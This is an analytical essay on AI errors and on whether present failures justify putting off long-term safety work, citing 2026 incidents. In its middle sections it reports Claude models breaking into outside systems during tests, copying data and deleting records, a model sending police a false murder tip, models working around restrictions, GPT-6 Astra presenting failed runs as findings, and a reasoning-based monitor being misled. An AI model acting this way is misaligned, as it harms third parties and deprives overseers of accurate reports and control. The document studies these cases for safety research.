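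### Errors that nobody notices

People have less reason to check a system that is usually right, so a more accurate system can let more errors through. As an invented example, suppose a system gets 10% of its answers wrong, and its users check every answer and catch 90% of the errors, so they miss errors in 1% of answers. If a better system gets only 2% wrong, but its users check one answer in ten with the same skill at spotting errors, they miss errors in about 1.8% of answers. People who kept checking every answer would benefit from the better system, but checking takes time, and people usually use the system to save time.

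Lawyers have filed citations invented by language models without checking them, and in Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study, people who did check models' answers often missed the mistakes. These cases show that people sometimes rely on wrong answers, but not how often. The typical harms are ordinary, such as a wrong payment, a missed deadline or a faulty piece of research. Each may be small, but an automated system can repeat the same mistake many times before anyone checks.

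Some errors in automated work can be mistaken for results. In Epoch AI's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, according to Hong and colleagues. Someone who read only the conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it.

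The writer Ethan Mollick (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI's remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes them harder to describe. This goes too far, since Fable 5.2 gave at least some wrong answers on about a quarter of the question families in Humanity's First Exam. But if simple errors become rarer, users will lose a useful warning, because anyone can see that a letter count is wrong, while noticing a badly designed experiment takes expertise and time.

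### Claude models in other organisations' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The first search had missed some records, so Anthropic did not find a fourth case until August, seven months after it happened.

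All four incidents took place during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic published a fuller assessment on 9 September:

| Model | What happened | How Anthropic judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The most concerning case, because the model discounted strong evidence that its surroundings were real |
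| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's. It copied user data and deleted records | Reckless, because the model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | It broke into unrelated organisations' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real | The model had tested whether its surroundings were real but misread the evidence |
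| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | No more severe than the others, on a preliminary assessment |

In July, Anthropic had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It now said that the models' reasoning had been biased towards whatever justified continuing, and that they had pursued the task recklessly.

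The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Separate copies of the model, given the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the original run and varied the evidence that the system was real. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The car-wash question showed a similar gap between what a model can work out and what it uses, but Mythos 5's mistakes tended to favour carrying on, which better factual recall would not obviously fix.

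The incidents also weaken the argument that errors will stop a harmful agent. In the compounding calculation, a failed step ends the attempt, but Mythos 5 looked for another way when something failed. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once (measured by pass@k), whereas safe behaviour has to hold on every run (measured by pass^k). According to the July report, quoted by Willison (2026), six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the first three incidents. Those six runs were enough for break-ins at three organisations.

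Despite the low average, the risk was high in some situations. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time, though only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. One safe run is also weak evidence of safety. The internal research model stopped its attack, but continued in most reruns.

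Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, coordinated with one another or tried to hide what they did. It considers what they did unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct an attack and additional safeguards are in place. Its new monitors can block actions as they happen, and they reliably caught the behaviour in later tests. But a monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A checker that relies on a model's account can repeat the model's mistake, so it may catch far fewer than nine in ten errors when those errors matter most.

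### A false tip to the police

A model can do harm with far less skill than it takes to break into a company. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which contained a tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. The page gave no description of the killer. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit sending forms.

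The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

The tip was one of several unintended actions reported in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. It attributed most of them to what it calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence also makes an agent more likely to finish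 useful work, so developers can't simply train it away.

Anthropic has changed its training to reduce such behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The danger in the police case came entirely from unreliability, because the model made up a fact and sent it to people who might have acted on it. A more capable model with the same tendency to make things up could have written a tip that got past the spam filter.

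## Whether present failures justify putting off long-term safety work

The deferral argument concerns systems much more capable than today's. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Language models fail simple questions.
2. A system that fails simple questions lacks what large-scale harm requires.
3. That lack will last, or people will see it ending in time to respond.
4. Safety work done now is worth less than the same work done later, or less than work on present harms.

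The conclusion needs all four premises. Kelly and colleagues tested models on an exam of easy questions, and no model was right every time. That is enough to establish that models fail simple questions, so the dispute is about the other three premises. Hardly anyone defends the whole argument. The best-known sceptics each accept only some of the premises, and *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a debate among many competing voices rather than between two sides.

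### Who holds which premise

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted comparison, likening worry about evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" he said in *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, where he also called current AI very limited. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he saw no "realistic path" to such dangers from the systems engineers were then building. By 2017 he thought that sentient AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that job losses were the more serious problem, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Ng's case rests on how far off the danger is and on present harms, so it would hold even if the AI of the time had never made a simple mistake.

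Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, comes closer to the full argument. He said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He added that AI improves gradually across many fields, so an all-powerful system could not suddenly appear and take over, reported in Korean by 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Earlier that month he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). LeCun does not reject all safety measures, though. In Seoul he compared AI development with building jets, and thought AI development would be the safer of the two if developers set proper safety standards.

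Gary Marcus accepts much of the evidence but draws the opposite conclusion, that these failures are a reason to regulate AI now. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable by design, and in 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In May 2023 he urged the US Senate to create an agency to oversee AI. He thinks a widely used but unreliable system is dangerous whether or not it ever becomes superintelligent.

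Other critics care mainly about priorities. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. A month earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) had argued in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to people whom AI is already harming. Neither argument depends on AI being incompetent, because a fairly competent system can still cause harm through bias and surveillance.

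Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton give the fullest statement of a related view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because people and organisations change slowly. They see no need to plan for what comes after those decades, since people will later be "better able to anticipate and prepare for whatever comes next". They also rank inequality, mass surveillance and similar harms far above the risk that an AI system will cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

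Even so, the essay supports a good deal of immediate work. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, whistleblower protections and more research on risks. They call these "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. They want to avoid drastic measures, such as restricting powerful models to a few companies, that would do harm if AI turned out to be normal technology.

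### Whether simple errors rule out large-scale harm

Language models broke into real companies' systems in 2026 even though they made simple errors. Their abilities are uneven, so simple errors don't show that a model is harmless, at least for harms that depend on software skills.

Kapoor and Narayanan have accepted part of this objection. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), they wrote that they had "underplayed the importance of jaggedness" and so had underestimated how fast AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. The admission is more credible because it weakens their own case. LeCun's position has a similar gap. In Seoul he said that current AI reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, and software development is the exception that matters most for cyberattacks.

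Still, a system that can hack may lack other abilities that the largest harms would require. Taking control of a country would take many skills at once, and lacking any one of them might stop the attempt. If so, the relevant failures are those in the skills an attempt would need.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and long, open-ended ones. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A long campaign against human opponents looks more like open-ended research than a mathematics test, so these rejections are much better evidence of a missing ability than a miscounted letter is.

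Some of the people most worried about AI also think that today's systems lack some capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities. According to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), one of his reasons was that current models' aims already diverge from human intentions enough to cause catastrophic damage, and that the models are not quite capable enough to do it. Amodei and LeCun can therefore agree that today's AI could not take over, but they disagree about how long that will remain true and what to do in the meantime.

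### Whether the lack will last

Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that the gap between capability and reliability protects against an AI takeover for now, but adds that "the gap won't stay open forever". Models have improved at hard tasks faster than most forecasters expected, while their consistency has improved more slowly. This slower progress is the best reason to think that some protection will last a while, but consistency is still improving.

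LeCun can't easily assume that the weakness he sees in current AI will last. He thinks AI needs a new kind of system that understands its surroundings and predicts what will happen next, and his company, AMI Labs, is trying to build one. If it succeeds, that weakness will disappear, and his confidence will have to rest on his other claim, that progress is gradual enough to leave time to respond.

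Gradual progress in each skill can still produce a rapid change in what a system can do. A reader explained why in a comment on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). If a human-like mind needs three abilities and AI systems acquire them one after another, the first two will probably be far above human level by the time the third reaches it.

Suppose a harmful plan needs three skills, and a system has a 99%, 99% and 5% chance of managing the three parts. The plan succeeds about 5% of the time. If the weakest skill improves to 90%, the plan succeeds 88% of the time. If the other two skills were at 50%, the same improvement would raise the chance of success from about 1% to only 23%. Someone who saw both systems fail before the improvement would have little idea which was closer to succeeding. The change need not be sudden, though, because the weakest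 skill might take years to improve.

### Whether anyone would see it ending

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, argued in a 2017 essay against putting off safety work until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is clearly near. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He argued that no sign of its approach would ever be clear enough for everyone to agree on.

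"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" takes its title from a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate mostly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but when it sounds, everyone knows they can leave without embarrassment. He expected people to see signs of AGI but hesitate to act on them, as the students did with the smoke.

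Yudkowsky gives historical examples of inventors who misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks that such estimates mainly reflect how hard a problem feels with current tools, and that it can feel just as hard when success is two years away as when it is decades away.

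Both examples are inventions that arrived sooner than expected, which limits what they prove. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" about flight when it really was decades off. The examples are good evidence that experts are unreliable judges of how far off an invention is, but not that dangerous AI is near.

Yudkowsky also wrote that researchers who use AI systems every day see how stupid the systems still are and conclude that AGI must be far off. He thought this impression would last until AI seemed smart in conversation, at which point it would already be AGI. But ChatGPT has seemed smart to many people in conversation without being AGI by most definitions, and a later commenter on the essay asked whether ChatGPT met the standard or their own impression was wrong. Yudkowsky seems to have been right that people would argue about what it meant for AI to seem smart in conversation,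 but wrong about when that would happen.

The break-ins of 2026 are a better test. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, many safety researchers attribute them to a failure to give models the right aims, which they expect to become more dangerous as models improve, while many security professionals blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun sides with the security professionals and blames leaky sandboxes, the test environments meant to keep models off the internet. Yudkowsky expected this kind of disagreement.

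But people reacted before there was agreement. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, the news spread much further than earlier warnings had. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks that the break-in at Hugging Face and AI's mathematical results had prepared the public to take notice. Days later, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. Coxon's departure was weak evidence about danger, much weaker than the break-ins, but it made worry about AI easier to express. In that respect it worked more like a fire alarm than Yudkowsky had thought possible.

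These events are also the best support for the deferral argument. Kapoor and Narayanan think the events confirm what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the models' misbehaviour became widely known while it was still far from causing serious harm. If later dangers also appear first in a mild form, there may be time to respond to each one.

Two features of the incidents make this less reassuring. First, they came to light slowly. According to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the first escapes within OpenAI happened in May, OpenAI disclosed them at the end of July, and outsiders understood how serious they were in August. Second, the agents were bad at hiding their tracks, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out. An agent capable of serious harm might also leave fewer traces, so the number of warnings could fall as the danger rises.

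An agreed scale could make such signs harder to dispute. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology, February 2026) defines five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation. At Level 1, signs of lost control appear only in research or controlled tests. At Level 2, there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point the same way. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the institute placed the recent incidents at Level 2. This is one organisation's judgement, and the scale could serve as an alarm only if developers and governments accepted it and agreed in advance what they would do at each level.

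### How long the work takes

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that a global priority must be urgent as well as important, and asks whether the threat of extinction from AI is as pressing as war, pandemics and climate change. It adds that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, companies should shut down their data centres at once. This judges urgency by how soon the threat will arrive, but urgency also depends on how long preparations take, because a warning helps only if it leaves enough time to finish them. Yudkowsky, borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing now.

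To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the necessary safety work takes five years. Two forecasters think dangerous systems are most likely to arrive in year 15, but one is much surer than the other. The table shows the chance each gives that the systems will arrive before the work is finished.

| Work starts | Work finishes | Chance of being late, sure forecaster | Chance of being late, unsure forecaster |
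|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 5 | 1% | 10% |
| In 3 years | Year 8 | 3% | 20% |
| In 5 years | Year 10 | 7% | 30% |

For the unsure forecaster, a five-year delay triples the risk, even though the work would still finish five years before the most likely date. That date is the same in both columns, so the difference between them comes from the probability of an early arrival. People who are unsure about AI progress should usually assign a higher probability to an early arrival than people who are confident that progress will be slow.

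Someone who waits for a warning before starting five years of safety work will finish late if the warning comes less than five years before the systems arrive, even if those systems are now fifty years away. Wilbur Wright was still misjudging the date of powered flight two years before it happened, so a five-year project that began when he changed his mind would have been late.

The timing still doesn't settle the matter, because early work may turn out to be useless. Suppose that work started now has a 40% chance of applying to the systems that eventually arrive, and that work started in five years has an 80% chance, because researchers will know more by then. On the unsure forecaster's figures, starting now gives a 36% chance of having useful work in time (0.4 × 0.9), and waiting gives 56% (0.8 × 0.7). Waiting is better if researchers can do only one. If they start now, and start again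 in year 5 should the early work prove useless, the chance rises to about 70%. The early work then adds 14 percentage points, and the question is whether that is worth its cost. (The example assumes that the date of arrival doesn't affect whether the work applies.)

The case for waiting depends on how much research on today's systems will carry over to more advanced ones. Some early work did carry over, though in 2015 it was reasonable to doubt that any would, because researchers had to guess what advanced AI would look like. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, with safety as one of their aims, showed how to train a system from people's comparisons of its behaviour. Developers later used the method to turn language models into assistants.

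Researchers now have real models to study. Anthropic could restart Claude Mythos 5 from points in its break-in and vary the evidence the model saw, an experiment nobody could have run in 2015. Such results are likely to carry over to later systems that work in a similar way, but fewer will if LeCun is right that human-level AI needs a different design. Ng's comparison with Mars is also much weaker now, because the systems that worry people most are developed directly from ones that researchers can test.

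Some of the delay comes from getting companies to use methods that already exist. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if OpenAI had used them. Alongside new research, they ask for practical tools and for changes in how companies are run, so that staff apply the methods. A company can't complete such changes in the weeks after a warning.

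In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued for starting safety work early. They estimated that 1% to 3% of AI publications are on safety, and urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Such rules let a government prepare without predicting when AI will reach those capabilities, which partly answers the worry about acting too soon.

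Newer statements are more urgent. Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He runs a company with a large stake in how governments regulate AI, but people outside such companies are concerned too. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which 72% wanted safety research to be a higher priority. The survey result doesn't show which kind of safety research they had in mind, so it only modestly supports long-term work.

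The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives examples of problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled, such as antibiotic resistance, public debt and the housing shortage. These examples are easier to remember than preparations that proved unnecessary, so they are weak evidence of how often early work helps. But they show that a distant problem can get harder to fix while people wait.

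### Present harms and future harms

The Nature editorial objects to work on future risks because it does damage, not because it comes too early. The editorial argues that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It says such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, made a similar complaint after Coxon's resignation. He calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and does not object to people discussing it, but considers it very harmful as the dominant topic (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

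*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether attention to future risks crowds out concern about present ones, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it can't show whether a legislature with little time or a funder with a fixed budget would address one at the expense of the other.

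The two sides also disagree about where research money goes now. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety research concentrates too heavily on harmful capabilities and neglects how people use AI. The AI Futures Project replies that, judging by papers at major conferences, research on topics such as bias and fairness outnumbers research on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. Both claims can be true because the two sides count different things as safety research.

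Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, object that the editorial ignores the consequences of being wrong. If critics dismiss an extreme risk and it turns out to be real, the loss is far larger than the effort wasted on a false alarm. But this reply seems to justify spending on any imaginable disaster, however unlikely, unless there is some reason to think the risk is probable enough to act on.

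Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can give a meaningful probability of catastrophic misalignment. They call the risk "speculative", meaning that it may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove the uncertainty.

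The AI Futures Project considers the distinction incoherent, since forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. The group argues that deep uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if the danger did not exist. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 and others thought that predicting a global disaster required too many unproven assumptions. The group admits that it chose a case where the worriers were right.

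The asteroid YR4 is a poor example for anyone who wants to postpone research. Astronomers studied it while the risk was still speculative because more measurements could settle the question. If the risk from advanced AI is of the same kind, that is a reason to investigate it early. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend research that would reduce the uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies, and both groups support transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reports and international cooperation. They disagree most sharply over access to powerful models. Wide access spreads power and helps defenders, which matters most if the main danger is people misusing AI or a few companies controlling it. Limited access makes more sense if the main danger is a model that nobody can control.

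### From rising scores to urgency

People also make the opposite inference, that rapid progress makes safety work urgent. Zvi (2026) gives a careful version in *AI #195*, writing that superintelligent AI researchers, or even AI systems able to overthrow governments, might arrive within a year "if trends continue and we don't slow down", but that "We also might not" see them. This inference also assumes that the trend continues, that benchmark scores track dangerous ability, and that early work is useful.

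Capabilities may not keep growing as quickly as they have, but the sceptics also extrapolate from the past when they assume that institutions will keep adopting new capabilities slowly. In his outline for a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes the normal-technology framework as correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Both trends could continue. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit their effects.

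Slow adoption protects mainly against dangers that come with wide use. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that an organisation would let an AI system make important decisions only after it had proved reliable at lesser ones. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests, before any organisation decided whether to trust the systems in this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor now say they had paid too little attention to risks from development and evaluation.

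The evidence that benchmark scores are rising is stronger than the evidence that higher scores mean more danger. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the score is weak evidence of whether it can practise law. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark, and much professional work can't be marked that way.

How much this weakens the case for urgency depends on the danger. A program can easily check whether an attack on a computer system succeeded, which makes hacking well suited to AI training and testing. Kapoor and Narayanan single out hacking as an urgent risk because agents can do it on their own. It is harder to check whether an AI can persuade a government to give up power, so rising scores are better evidence of a growing threat from cyberattacks than of an approaching takeover. Direct tests of a dangerous skill are better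 evidence of risk than high mathematics scores or mistakes in counting letters.

Even if both premises hold, urgency doesn't justify every early measure. In the illustration, work with a 40% chance of carrying over added 14 points, but a 5% chance would have reduced that to about 2. A measure can also do harm if the forecast is wrong. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligent system, but it would concentrate power if no such system appeared. The inference from trends is strongest for measures that are cheap, easy to reverse or useful even if the forecast is wrong.

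### Work on honesty and calibration

Some research helps with both present errors and long-term risks. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that work on current problems could help prevent extinction threats. Research on honesty and calibration is probably the clearest example, and Bengio and colleagues list honesty among the research problems that matter most for advanced systems.

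A user who asks a model for an obscure date is better off if it answers only when it is likely to be right. A developer who supervises an agent for days has the same need across many more steps, because nobody can check them all. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra presented its failed runs as a finding, and a monitor that relied on Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed its break-in. If agents accurately reported what they had done and how sure they were, people would know which steps to check. The penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose, and the training methods that reward accurate confidence, are early attempts to make models report accurately, and researchers can test them on questions with known answers.

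However, calibration about facts may not carry over to an agent's reports about itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly but gave a wrong account of its method. Researchers could test whether calibration carries over by training a model on factual questions with penalties for false answers, then comparing its reports of its own actions with the logs.

Other fixes for simple errors have less long-term value. A better tokeniser, for example, would not help people tell whether a more capable system had reported its actions truthfully.
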